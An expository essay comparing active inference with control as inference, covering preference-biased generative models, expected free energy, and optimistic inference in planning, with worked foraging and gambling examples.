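# Biased generative models in active inference and whether perception should be veridical

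## Generative models and three ways they can depart from the truth

Active inference is a theory of how brains and artificial agents perceive, learn and act. It treats all three as inference with the agent's probability model of its world. The agent's goals are part of this model, as outcomes to which the agent gives extra probability in advance. A warm-blooded animal, for example, "expects" a blood temperature of 37°C and acts to make that expectation come true. Most accounts of decision-making instead separate goals from beliefs and represent the goals as a measure of reward.

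*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of giving an agent goals. Control as inference, a rival formalism to active inference, keeps the agent's world model accurate and adds goals from outside, whereas active inference builds the goals into the model, so that it "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". This difference matters because agents also use their models to perceive. If wanting something raises the probability the model assigns to it, an agent might see what it hopes to see.

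### Where the theory came from

The idea that perception depends on an internal model is much older than active inference. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) traces it to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who thought that perceivers use internal models to match and anticipate sensory input. Helmholtz also introduced a thermodynamic quantity called free energy, but he did not connect it to perception. Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel did so much later, in a neural network called the Helmholtz machine.

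The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea to action. In *A free energy principle for the brain* (2006), Friston, Kilner and Harrison argued that a system can lower its free energy (here a measure of mismatch between probability distributions) through action, by changing how it samples the environment, or through perception, by changing the distribution that its internal state encodes. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) applied this to the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must first back away from a hill to gather the momentum to climb it. The agent solved the problem without a reward signal, using a probability distribution over desired states that largely served in place of a reward.

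By 2010 Friston was presenting free energy as a theme common to most large theories of brain function, and the approach has since become more ambitious. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, review the claim that active inference subsumes Bayesian decision theory, optimal control and reinforcement learning, among others. They find formal correspondences with six such frameworks, which means that one can write the objective functions in a shared form. Whether brains compute anything of the kind is a separate, empirical question. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, likewise separates the general principle from the particular theories of brain processes that researchers have drawn from it.

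### The world and the agent's model of it

An agent has no direct access to most of what matters to it. It has *observations*, such as a sensation of warmth, and must use them to infer *hidden states*, such as the temperature of the heat source. This example comes from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020).

The *generative process* is the set of actual causes in the world that produce the agent's observations and respond to its actions. The *generative model* is the agent's own probability model of hidden states, observations and the effects of action. *Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) stresses that the two can differ a great deal. The process is the "ground truth", and the agent uses the model to predict how the process will respond. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré use different letters for the two kinds of state, w for those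 of the environment and s for those in the model. The distinction matters because, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, the hidden states in a model may correspond to nothing in the external world.

A model is *veridical* when its probabilities and estimates fit the generative process in the respects that the model represents. The definition is limited to those respects because no agent represents everything.

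### Bayes' rule and free energy

Suppose an animal forages in places where food is present 20% of the time. Before searching a place, it can sniff for a scent, which it smells on 80% of the occasions when food is there and on 20% of those when there is none. If the animal smells the scent, how probable is food?

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

Here s is the hidden state (food or no food) and o is the observation (scent or no scent). The *prior*, p(s), is the probability of the state before the observation. The *likelihood*, p(o|s), is the probability of the observation if that state holds. The *posterior*, p(s|o), is the probability of the state after the observation. The denominator, p(o), is the *model evidence*, the total probability that the model gives to the observation across both states.

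Out of 100 visits, there is food on 20, and the animal smells the scent on 16 of those. There is no food on the other 80, and the animal smells the scent on 16 of those too. So it smells the scent on 32 visits, and there is food on half of them, which makes the posterior probability of food given the scent 0.5.

With two hidden states anyone can work out p(o) by hand. With the number of states that a real environment contains, the sum is usually out of reach, so active inference borrows an approximation from statistics. The agent holds a provisional distribution over hidden states, q(s), and adjusts it until it lies as close as possible to the true posterior. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

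KL[q || p] = Σ q(s) ln ( q(s) / p(s) )

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Variational free energy* adds one more term to it:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The quantity −ln p(o) is the *surprise* of the observation, which is larger the less probable the observation was under the model. The agent can compute F without already having the posterior, because F also equals the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s), and that expression contains only the agent's provisional beliefs and its model.

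In the foraging example, the animal has just smelled the scent but has not yet updated, so q still gives food a probability of 0.2. The divergence from the correct posterior is 0.19 and the surprise is −ln 0.32, or 1.14, which makes F about 1.33. As the animal revises q towards 0.5, the divergence falls to zero and F falls to 1.14. Changing q cannot lower F any further, because q does not appear in the surprise term. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, conclude that an agent with a fixed model can lower its surprise only by acting to get different observations.

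This gives perception and action a common objective. But in the foraging example, the *absence* of scent has a probability of 0.68 and hence a surprise of only 0.39, so an animal with a perfectly accurate model that acted only to lower its surprise would seek out places that don't smell of food. (The dark-room problem, the worry that such an agent would shut itself away from all stimulation, is related.) The model has to be biased towards food, and in active inference the agent's preferences provide that bias.

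Friston and colleagues simulated an extreme case. In their environment, the agent's state would decay to rest if left alone, but the agent's model predicted motion along a Lorenz attractor, a looping and chaotic path. The model also gave this expected motion a very high *precision* (inverse variance), equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.00034, so sensory evidence could hardly shift the expectation. Action therefore had to remove the mismatch, and it drove the agent around the chaotic path even when the researchers pushed it off course. When they switched action off, the agent drifted about the resting point. They write that action tries to "conceal" the discrepancy between the model's equations and the world's. The model was wrong about the environment, but the agent's behaviour made its predictions roughly correct.

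### A common setting

To compare active inference with control as inference, Millidge and colleagues set both in a *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent receives an observation that depends on that state, and the agent acts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observed" means that the agent sees only the observations and must infer the states. POMDPs are the usual choice for active inference, and *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2026) still describes them as the typical model for decisions under uncertainty. Researchers more often formulate control as inference for the simpler case in which the agent sees the states directly, but it works in a POMDP too.

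For given actions a, the agent's model of such a process is a product of simple pieces:

p(s₁) × p(o₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × p(o₂|s₂) × …

A generative model has a prior over the starting state, an observation model (how states produce observations) and a transition model (how states change under action). For the foraging animal, the prior is the 20% probability, the observation model describes how reliable the scent is, and the transition model might describe how likely the animal is to find food after walking to the next clearing.

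This product does not include the agent's goals. As Millidge and colleagues observe, an agent could infer states and actions well in this "value-free" setting and still not behave adaptively. Control as inference adds goals by attaching an extra "optimality variable", whose probability rises with reward, and leaves the product itself unchanged. Active inference adds them by changing the probabilities of the outcomes themselves. Most current versions of active inference then score each plan by its expected free energy, a quantity related to F but defined over future outcomes.

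### Omission, error and preference bias

The POMDP also makes it easier to see how a model can fail to match the world. Tschantz and colleagues note that a model built for action may leave out whatever is irrelevant to behaviour, and may also contain specific misrepresentations that happen to be useful. A further useful distinction is whether the agent's wants produced those misrepresentations.

*Omission* leaves detail out of a model, but what remains can still be veridical. Suppose that food is present on 35% of summer visits and 5% of winter visits, and that the animal forages equally in both seasons. A model with no variable for season will give a 20% probability of food all year round. The animal will do worse than a rival that tracks the seasons, but 20% is the correct probability for visits that it cannot tell apart.

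*Error* means representing something incorrectly. An animal that was lucky on four of its only ten visits may settle on a prior of 0.4. It may also overestimate the scent's reliability at 95%. More experience will tend to correct such errors, which are as likely to make the animal too pessimistic as too optimistic.

*Preference bias* is a departure from veridical probabilities caused by what the agent wants. If hunger raises the animal's prior for food from 0.2 to 0.6 while the world and the scent stay the same, its posterior after smelling the scent is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. The animal will actually find food half the time in this situation.

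| | Accurate prior (0.2) | Inflated prior (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of food after scent | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Probability of food after no scent | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Surprise of smelling the scent | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| Surprise of smelling nothing | 0.39 | 0.82 |

The two lower rows show the benefit of the bias. The inflated prior makes the scent the less surprising observation, so an animal that acts to lower its surprise will now head for places that smell of food. The drawback, shown in the two upper rows, is that the animal misjudges where it is. In this small example the same prior causes both effects, so the animal can't have the motivation without the misperception.

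The size of the prior is not enough to identify a preference bias. A second animal might live in a richer forest where food is present 60% of the time. It would also have a prior of 0.6 and a posterior of 0.86, and both would be correct. Its prior is unbiased even if it likes food as much as the hungry animal does. A prior is also not a bias merely because it pulls an estimate away from the sensory evidence. Before the first animal became hungry, it put the probability of food at only 0.5 after a cue that is right 80% of the time. This estimate was correct because food is rare in its forest. A prior that matches real frequencies makes estimates more accurate on average, which is its ordinary role in Bayes' rule.

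Preference bias differs from ordinary error in its cause, which an experiment can sometimes identify. If an experimenter feeds the animal without changing its evidence and the prior drops back to 0.2, hunger caused the bias. The test works less well for preferences that don't vary. Tschantz and colleagues allow that an agent might acquire its preferences over evolutionary time, and nobody can switch off a mammal's preference for a blood temperature of 37°C to see what it would otherwise have expected.

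The foraging example biases the prior over the present state of the world, where bias does the most harm to perception. Some real systems have the same bias. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (2022) analyses a robot controller whose estimate of its current state is always biased towards the goal. But an agent could instead attach its preferences only to future observations, and keep its prior over the present, observation model and transition model as accurate as it can. Sweeney and colleagues formulate the theory this way, putting the agent's goals in a separate preference distribution over observations. Millidge, by contrast, describes active inference agents as having a model that "blends reward-driven and veridical perception". Da Costa and colleagues say both that minimising free energy keeps beliefs about a heat source close to its true temperature and that the agent's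 model may include an "optimism bias" that assigns higher probability to preferred sensations. These two claims are compatible only if the optimism bias doesn't affect the agent's estimate of the present.

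## Two ways to put goals into a probabilistic model

A preference's place in the model partly determines whether it can distort what an agent perceives. Millidge and colleagues compared the objectives of control as inference and active inference term by term. In a 2021 thesis, Millidge returned to the comparison and traced part of the difference between the two objectives to another cause.

### Control as inference

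The optimality variable, O, is a yes-or-no variable with one copy for each time step, and O = 1 means that the step was optimal. (The lower-case o still stands for an observation.) Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, ties its probability to the reward, r:

p(O=1|s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability, which is a mild restriction because one can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them. The agent then assumes that O = 1 at every step and works out which actions it would have taken in that case.

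Levine concedes that the exponential looks arbitrary at first, but it conveniently makes the probability of a whole course of events, given success, proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward. Suppose one path leads with certainty to food (reward 0) and another to nothing (reward −2), and an animal was equally likely to take either. Given success, the probability that it took the first path is 1 / (1 + 0.14), or 0.88. Dividing the rewards by a "temperature" below 1 makes the agent more decisive. As the temperature falls towards zero, the agent comes to pick the best path every time.

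Mathematically, the agent treats success as one more thing it has observed. Its objective is therefore the variational free energy with O added:

L = E[ln q(s,a) − ln p(s,a,o,O)]

E is an average under the agent's beliefs, q, which consist of a belief about the state, q(s), and a policy, q(a|s). The model is a product of four pieces: p(O|s,a), p(o|s), p(a|s) and p(s|s′,a′), where s′ and a′ are the previous state and action. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and grouping each piece with the matching belief gives:

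L = − E[ln p(O|s,a)] + KL[q(s) || p(s|s′,a′)] + E[KL[q(a|s) || p(a|s)]] − E[ln p(o|s)]

The agent minimises L, so it does better when each of these terms is small. The first, the *reward* term, equals minus the expected reward, because ln p(O=1|s,a) is r.

The second term, the *state divergence*, compares the agent's belief about the state with its transition model's prediction. Millidge and colleagues set the two equal, which makes this term zero. If the agent could let them differ, it would assume that chance events will turn out in its favor and take too many risks.

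The *action divergence* compares the policy with a prior over actions. If the prior is uniform, the agent lowers this term by raising the entropy of its policy. (Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 for a certain outcome and ln 2, or 0.69, for a fair coin.) So the agent acts as randomly as the rewards allow, which gives it a crude form of exploration. The term drops out if the agent compares fixed sequences of actions, or *plans*, instead of policies.

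The last term is the *observation ambiguity*. Levine's version doesn't have it because the agent sees the state directly. A planning agent has not yet received the observation, so it averages over the observations it expects, and the term becomes the average entropy of the observation given the state. An agent that minimises this term prefers places where its senses are reliable.

### Active inference

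Active inference adds no variable. It replaces the model's probabilities for future observations with the preference prior, p̃(o), where the tilde marks a distribution that the agent's goals have biased. To make the comparison with reward possible, one can define it as:

p̃(o) ∝ exp(r(o))

Each extra unit of reward then makes an observation about 2.7 times as probable. The 2020 paper prints this proportionality with ln p̃(o) on the left, and the thesis repeats it. This must be a mistake, because exp(r) is always positive and the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The paper also treats fitting the preference prior as equivalent to seeking reward, which follows only from the version above.

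The agent scores each plan, π, by its expected free energy:

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s|π)]

Here the average is over the states and observations that the agent expects if it follows the plan. The next step is to split the biased model into p̃(o), the preferred observations, and p(s|o,π), the states that would explain them. If the agent's inference is roughly correct, its own posterior q(s|o,π) can stand in for p(s|o,π), and the expression becomes:

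G(π) = − E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL[q(s|o,π) || q(s|π)]]

(The first line of this derivation in the 2020 paper has a stray minus sign that is absent from the main derivation in the thesis.) A good plan has a low G. The first term is the *preference fit*, which makes G lower when the agent expects observations that have high probability under p̃. The second is the expected *information gain*, which is how far the agent expects the observation to move its beliefs about the state.

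The foraging animal puts the probability of food at 0.2 before it sniffs. It expects to smell the scent 32% of the time, and smelling it would raise the probability to 0.5, a divergence of 0.22 from the prior. Otherwise the probability would fall to 0.06, a divergence of 0.08. The expected information gain from sniffing is the weighted average of these divergences, about 0.13. An active inference agent counts this gain in favour of sniffing even if it doesn't like the scent, while control as inference has no term for information gain.

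### Three options with nothing to gain

The difference is easiest to see when no outcome is better than any other. Suppose that a coin lies in a closed box and is equally likely to show heads or tails. The agent has a flat preference prior and can do one of three things:

- A: open the box and look at the coin.
- B: toss a second coin, which gives a random signal with no bearing on the box.
- C: look at a coin that it already knows is lying heads up on the table.

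Every option has the same reward and the same preference fit, so we can leave both out. The score is then minus the ambiguity for control as inference and the information gain for active inference. Higher scores are better.

| | Ambiguity | Information gain | Control as inference | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open the box | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B: toss another coin | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
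| C: look at the known coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both formalisms, the probability of a plan is proportional to the exponential of its score, given a uniform prior over plans. The active inference agent therefore opens the box 50% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 25% of the time. The agent using control as inference avoids noise but does not seek information, so it opens the box 40% of the time, looks at the known coin 40% of the time and tosses the second coin 20% of the time.

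Millidge and colleagues describe the ambiguity term as absent from active inference. I.e. an active inference agent would have no aversion to unreliable signals as such, which fits its indifference between B and C. But whether the term is absent depends on how one writes expected free energy. Information gain equals the entropy of the observations that the agent expects, minus their average entropy given the state. Substituting this gives a form that Da Costa and colleagues call risk plus ambiguity:

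G(π) = KL[q(o|π) || p̃(o)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

H stands for entropy, and the second term is the same ambiguity as before. So if both agents attach the same rewards to observations, their scores differ (apart from a constant) only by the entropy of the observations they expect. That entropy is 0.69 for A and B and 0 for C, which accounts for every gap between the last two columns of the table. The active inference agent penalizes ambiguity but also favors a wide range of possible observations, and in option B these two effects cancel out.

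Risk plus ambiguity is one of four ways of writing expected free energy that *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) collects from the literature. That paper treats deriving all four from one definition as a problem in its own right, so it is unsafe to infer much from whether a term appears in any one of them.

The ambiguity term in control as inference is also less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on Millidge and colleagues' choice to keep the future observation in the objective. If the agent instead sums over the observations it might receive and conditions only on success, the term disappears and all three options score 0. When he wrote the thesis, Millidge knew of no experiments on how the term affects performance.

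### How much of the difference comes from the goals

The 2020 paper attributes the information gain to the way active inference encodes goals, as a prior instead of a likelihood. The thesis gives a different explanation. Millidge argues there that expected free energy is not the only way, or the most natural one, to extend variational free energy to future observations. A more direct extension is what he calls the *free energy of the future*:

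FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

FEF differs from G only in using q(s|o), the belief after the observation, in place of q(s|π), the belief before it. This reverses the sign of the information gain, so an agent that minimises FEF tries to reach its goals while learning as little as possible. G equals FEF minus the expected information gain. Millidge writes that the exploratory properties of expected free energy are "simply present by construction".

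A technical reason to prefer FEF is that it is never smaller than the surprise the agent expects under its preference prior, just as ordinary free energy is never smaller than surprise. Expected free energy lies below that expected surprise when the agent's inference is accurate, and the agent can lower expected free energy by learning more, without getting any closer to what it prefers.

Millidge concludes that control as inference is in effect active inference with FEF as its objective, apart from the ambiguity term. Later in the chapter, he also writes control as inference using the belief the agent holds after the observation. The state divergence is then no longer zero but equals the information gain, which counts as a penalty. In the example, the score for opening the box falls from 0 to −0.69, and the best option is to look at the coin whose face the agent already knows.

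The thesis generalises this into two families of objective. With an *evidence objective*, the agent maximises the average log probability of its observations under the preference prior. With a *divergence objective*, it minimises the KL divergence between the observations it expects and the preference prior. The two differ by the entropy of the expected observations, which is the source of the information gain. Millidge illustrated the difference using a preference prior with peaks at 1 and 4. Optimising the evidence objective concentrated the predicted outcomes in a narrow spike at the higher peak, while optimising the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. Expected free energy belongs to neither family, though it includes information gain, as the divergence objective does.

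An agent's curiosity depends little on whether its model is biased. A designer could give an agent a divergence objective and still keep its goals outside the model.

### The lost degree of freedom

The remaining difference does come from how the agent encodes its goals. Millidge and colleagues write that active inference "loses a degree of freedom" by mixing value into the generative model. They show what they mean with a variant that they call *likelihood-AIF* (AIF is short for active inference). In this variant the bias goes into the observation model, p̃(o|s), and the prior over states stays accurate. The objective has three terms:

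− E[ln p̃(o|s)] + KL[q(s) || p(s|s′,a′)] + KL[q(a|s) || p(a|s)]

Setting ln p̃(o|s) equal to ln p(O|s,a) makes active inference identical to control as inference for an agent that sees the state directly. The observation model then plays the role of the optimality variable, and nothing represents how states actually produce observations. Millidge and colleagues say that value has "hijacked" the observation model. Control as inference keeps separate likelihoods for observations and success.

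For the foraging animal, the accurate observation model gives the scent a probability of 0.8 if there is food and 0.2 if there is none. Suppose we replace these two entries with the exponentials of the rewards, which are 0 for food and −2 for no food. The entries become 1 and 0.14, and now describe how much the animal wants food rather than how reliable the scent is. If the animal used them to interpret a real scent, it would put the probability of food at 0.65 instead of the correct 0.5.

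The thesis shows that the agent can lose a different term instead, depending on where the bias goes:

| Where the goal goes | Term that carries the goal | Term that the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| A separate optimality variable | − E[ln p(O\|s,a)] | None |
| The observation model | − E[ln p̃(o\|s)] | Observation ambiguity |
| The prior over states | KL[q(s\|o) \|\| p̃(s)] | State divergence |

In the last row, the observation model is accurate again, but the agent's preferred states replace those its transition model predicts. Millidge calls the first row an *exogenous* encoding of value and the other two *endogenous*. He expects endogenous encodings to favour exploration, because the terms they remove tend to keep an agent in familiar states. Exogenous encodings should suit cases where leaving familiar states is harmful, such as learning from a fixed set of data.

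A designer can also bias q, the agent's inferences, and leave the model accurate. Millidge considers this a separate design choice, since an agent with a biased model makes biased predictions but need not make biased inferences. If the goals are exogenous, the choice changes only a sign. If they are endogenous, biasing q reverses the direction of the KL divergence, and the agent concentrates on one peak of a distribution instead of covering all of them.

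Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, suggest a way around this loss. They treat active inference as control-as-inference in a partially observed world, with the cost defined on observations. For past steps, their observation model contains the measurement noise of the sensors, and the agent uses it to estimate the state. The cost function replaces it for future steps, where the agent uses it to choose actions. In their demonstration, the switch comes at step 50. The agent therefore keeps the accurate observation model it needs for perception, but it has no such model for future steps, so it can't take account of how reliable its senses will be.

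Imohiosen and colleagues also regard the optimality variable as just a way of turning a general cost function into a log-likelihood. Levine similarly points out that deleting the variable and multiplying the model by exp(r) directly gives the same inferences. The important question is whether the original observation model is still there after goals are added, and the presence of an extra variable doesn't settle it.

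### Veridical perception or biased perception

Millidge and colleagues connect control as inference, with its accurate model and external goals, to mainstream machine learning and to the modularity thesis that perception and action are separate systems. They argue that an active inference agent has no unbiased model to predict the likely consequences of its actions, and that biased perception is crucial to behaving adaptively. They link this to enactive and embodied views of the mind, which treat perception and action as one continuous loop.

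The thesis describes the two approaches as different inference problems. An agent using control as inference assumes it will have acted optimally and infers what it will have done. An active inference agent strongly believes it will observe desirable things and infers its most likely actions given that belief. Millidge adds that veridical perception is "unnecessary" on the second view, because the purpose of perception is to support action.

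I think the equations support only part of this. Expected free energy contains two distributions over future observations: q(o|π), which the agent expects if it follows the plan, and p̃(o), which it prefers. The agent chooses between plans by comparing the two. If its expectations were already biased to match its preferences, every plan would fit those preferences equally well, and the agent would have no reason to choose one over another. So an agent that plans by expected free energy needs a forecast that its preferences have not distorted. Millidge says much the same about a related objective of his own, which he describes as minimising the difference between "our veridical beliefs about the future and our desires". The philosophical reading fits likelihood-AIF much better, because the agent's only observation model there is the biased one.

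### Gottwald and Braun's objection

An agent with both a forecast and a preference prior needs a way to combine them. In *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Gottwald and Braun argue that active inference has no principled way to do this. In ordinary variational inference, the agent fits its beliefs to a fixed target, which is its model with the actual observations filled in. To get actions from the same procedure, active inference has to build a new target from the generative model and the preference prior. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to build it, and Gottwald and Braun find two proposals in the literature.

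The more popular way leaves the model's predictions unchanged and makes actions with lower expected free energy more probable. But expected free energy depends on the agent's beliefs about future states, which the agent is also adjusting. As the beliefs move towards the target, the target moves too, and it becomes unclear what the minimisation achieves. In practice, researchers mostly ignore this dependence and update beliefs about states with one free energy and beliefs about actions with another. Gottwald and Braun point out that this is a design choice, and that the combined process is no longer a single variational inference. In their grid-world simulations, agents could act very differently depending on whether the calculation included the dependence.

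The other proposal is to multiply the model by the preference prior directly, which keeps the target fixed. But Gottwald and Braun show that this is a special case of control as inference, in which the probability of success given an observation is p̃(o) and the reward is ln p̃(o). This version of active inference is therefore no longer distinct from control as inference. Some recent papers acknowledge the overlap. For example, *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) introduces active inference as a form of control as inference that needs no explicit reward function.

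Gottwald and Braun also ask whether an agent should try to *match* a desired distribution or just make desirable outcomes likely. Suppose the animal's preference prior gives food a probability of 0.8 and no food 0.2, and the animal can visit one of three clearings. The first always has food. The second has food on 80% of visits, and the animal can see clearly whether it does. In the third, the animal has an 80% chance of sensing food whether or not any is there.

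| | Expected free energy (lower is better) | Probability of success (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Food every time | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Food on 80% of visits, clearly visible | 0 | 0.68 |
| Random sensation of food, 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The active inference agent prefers the second clearing because its outcomes match the preference prior exactly. An animal that conditions on success prefers the clearing that always has food. Expected free energy ranks the second clearing best and the third worst, even though both give the same distribution of sensations.

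A defender of active inference can reply that 0.8 was the wrong number for an animal that always wants food. This is fair, because with a preference prior of 0.99, expected free energy is about 0.01 for the first clearing and 0.43 for the second, so the animal makes the sensible choice. But the preference prior then has to represent how often an agent wants each outcome, not just how much the agent likes it.

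### Attempts at a single objective

Several later papers address the first part of the objection, though they don't name it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that an agent can plan by expected free energy while minimising an ordinary variational free energy. The method multiplies the generative model by a preference prior and by *epistemic priors*, which give extra probability to informative plans and states. With the right priors, the free energy equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term. Nuijten (2026), in a later paper of the same title, presents this as restoring consistency with the free energy principle, since planning becomes the same kind of inference as perception and learning. In Nuijten's experiments, the epistemic priors produced information-seeking, and the method scaled to environments that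 existing tabular versions of active inference could not handle.

This answers the charge that perception and action need separate objectives, but it doesn't fully answer the one about the moving target. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which extends the construction to agents that are still learning their models, gives formulas for the epistemic priors. Each prior is the exponential of a quantity calculated from the agent's current beliefs, q, so the priors change when the beliefs do. The paper also notes that proper planning over policies needs a further correction to cancel the reward that free energy gives for random action.

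*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026), by contrast, objects to epistemic priors because they build the drive for information into the agent's model of the world and give it a fixed weight. It instead makes the drive a constraint on inference. The agent must expect to gain at least a certain amount of information, and the drive has no effect when a plan already meets that requirement. The paper likewise argues that desired outcomes are requirements on the result of inference and should not be treated as things the agent knows in advance.

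## Optimistic inference: assuming good luck when planning for success

Control as inference keeps the agent's world model accurate, but assuming success can still distort what the agent expects to happen. *Optimistic inference* is the error of inferring from this assumption that chance events will turn out well.

### A safe act and a gamble

Suppose an agent has to choose between two acts. The safe act always yields 2. The gamble yields 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it yields 0.5 on average. The agent knows all of this, and its prior over the two acts is uniform.

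We subtract the largest reward, 5, from each reward, and the probability of success is then exp(r), where r is the result. This gives 0 for a win, −3 for the safe act and −5 for a loss, with probabilities of success of 1, 0.050 and 0.007. In 1,000 tries of each act, the safe act succeeds about 50 times. The gamble wins 100 times, and all of these wins count as successes, as do about 6 of the 900 losses. That makes 156 successes, of which 106 (68%) came from the gamble. Of those 106, 100 (94%) were wins.

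An agent that conditions on success gambles 68% of the time and believes that a gamble has a 94% chance of winning. It expects to earn 3.85 on average but will actually earn 0.98, less than the 2 it would earn by always playing safe.

If we know that a gambler succeeded, the probability that the gamble paid off is indeed 94%. But using that figure to decide whether to gamble is like estimating a lottery's odds by interviewing only its winners. A planner needs the probability of winning given only that it gambles, which is still 10%.

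The agent's wants cause this error, which makes it a preference bias. If the prize fell from 5 to 2, the agent's believed chance of winning would fall from 94% to 45%, even though the actual odds would be the same. The generative model stays veridical, and only the beliefs the agent derives from it are biased.

### Where the optimism comes from

Levine traces the problem to the way the agent values an action. A standard planner adds the immediate reward to the *expected* value of the next state. Conditioning on success produces a different rule:

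Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln E[exp(V)]

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. Because of the exponential, one very good outcome can dominate the average even if it is unlikely. The gamble is worth ln(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9), or 2.76, which is more than the safe act's 2. Levine warns that such an agent might take extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward.

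Levine also describes the error as an assumption that the agent can control chance. Exact inference adjusts the agent's beliefs about its actions and about how the world will respond. The second adjustment carries a penalty, the state divergence of the previous section. In the example, raising the believed probability of winning from 10% to 94% incurs a penalty of 1.96, but it also raises the gamble's apparent average reward from 0.5 to 4.71. The net value is 2.76, calculated from unrounded figures. The agent assumes good luck because the gain in apparent reward exceeds the penalty.

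The problem doesn't arise in deterministic worlds. If an action can lead to only one next state, learning that the agent succeeded can't change the probability of that state, and ln E[exp(V)] equals V. Conditioning on success then changes only the agent's beliefs about its own actions, as it should.

Even very little randomness can be a problem, because the size of the rewards matters too. More than 98% of the time, an agent that conditions on success would give up the safe reward of 2 for a one-in-a-million chance at a reward of 20.

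### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to forbid the second adjustment. The agent's beliefs about transitions have to equal those of its model:

q(next state | s,a) = p(next state | s,a)

The same goes for the starting state, which conditioning on success would otherwise also shift. Only the policy can change. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the ordinary expectation of V, so the gamble is worth 0.5. The gamble has weight exp(0.5) and the safe act has weight exp(2), so the probability of choosing the gamble is 18%.

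| | Conditioning on success | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble (safe act: 2) | 2.76 | 0.50 |
| Probability of gambling | 68% | 18% |
| Believed chance of winning | 94% | 10% |
| Average reward the agent expects | 3.85 | 1.73 |
| Average reward it earns | 0.98 | 1.73 |
| Probability of gambling at temperature 0.5 | 98% | 5% |

The remaining 18% comes from randomness rather than optimism. This agent correctly rates the gamble as worse but still acts as randomly as the rewards allow. The last row separates the two causes by halving the temperature, which nearly stops the second agent from gambling but makes the first gamble almost every time.

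Holding the dynamics fixed makes the agent's inference less accurate by the usual standard. Exact conditioning on success achieves the lowest possible free energy, and in this example Levine's constraint raises it by 0.94. Levine calls the constraint "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from standard probabilistic modelling, then shows that it is a form of structured variational inference, which finds the best approximation within a restricted family of distributions. Here the restriction is that the agent can change its actions but not its luck. The probabilities themselves don't encode this restriction, so the designer has to add it.

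Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, reaches the expected-reward rule without an optimality variable. Tolpin treats the policy itself as the unknown quantity and weights each policy by the exponential of its expected return. Tolpin contrasts this with control as inference, which, in a one-step problem with random rewards, exponentiates the realized reward before averaging. In the gamble, Tolpin's rule gives the same 18% as Levine's remedy.

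Luck could still affect the computation. Tolpin's algorithm estimates returns by simulating many candidate policies in parallel and giving more weight to those that do well. If each candidate had its own random events, some would gain weight just because their simulation was lucky. Tolpin makes the candidates share the same random events so that differences in weight reflect differences between the policies.

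### Planning as its own type of inference

Levine's constraint works, but it can look like a patch on a method that should not have needed one. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that researchers had been using the wrong type of inference. Several standard types maximise the same average log-probability plus an entropy bonus, and they differ only in which entropy they count:

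| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The whole distribution over states and actions | All of it |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable course of events | None |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions | All of it except the entropy of the actions |
| Planning | The best policy | That of each next state, given the current state and action |

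Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues added the last row. An agent chooses its policy, so planning should give no bonus for uncertainty about what to do. But the agent's actions should still be able to depend on the states it reaches, which marginal MAP rules out. They prove that their entropy term yields the best policy exactly, and that planning, MAP and marginal MAP all agree when the world is deterministic.

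They tested this on 5,000 small decision problems with random transition probabilities. Their algorithm, value belief propagation, only approximates planning inference in these problems, but when transitions were highly random it chose better actions than exact versions of the other types of inference. When transitions were close to deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better.

A second test required the agent to react to events. The agent had to be at a goal location at the end of a short episode, and a setting determined how much control it had over its movements. At the highest setting, it could jump to any location, but the right jump depended on where it was. Lower settings made it more likely to land on the goal whatever it did. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 at the highest setting and 0.33 at any lower one.

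Value belief propagation did not turn the knob and scored 1. A planner based on marginal MAP used five actions to turn the knob down and scored 0.33, because it could not plan to choose its last move based on its location. This error is almost the opposite of optimism, since the planner underestimated its ability to adapt later and so was too cautious.

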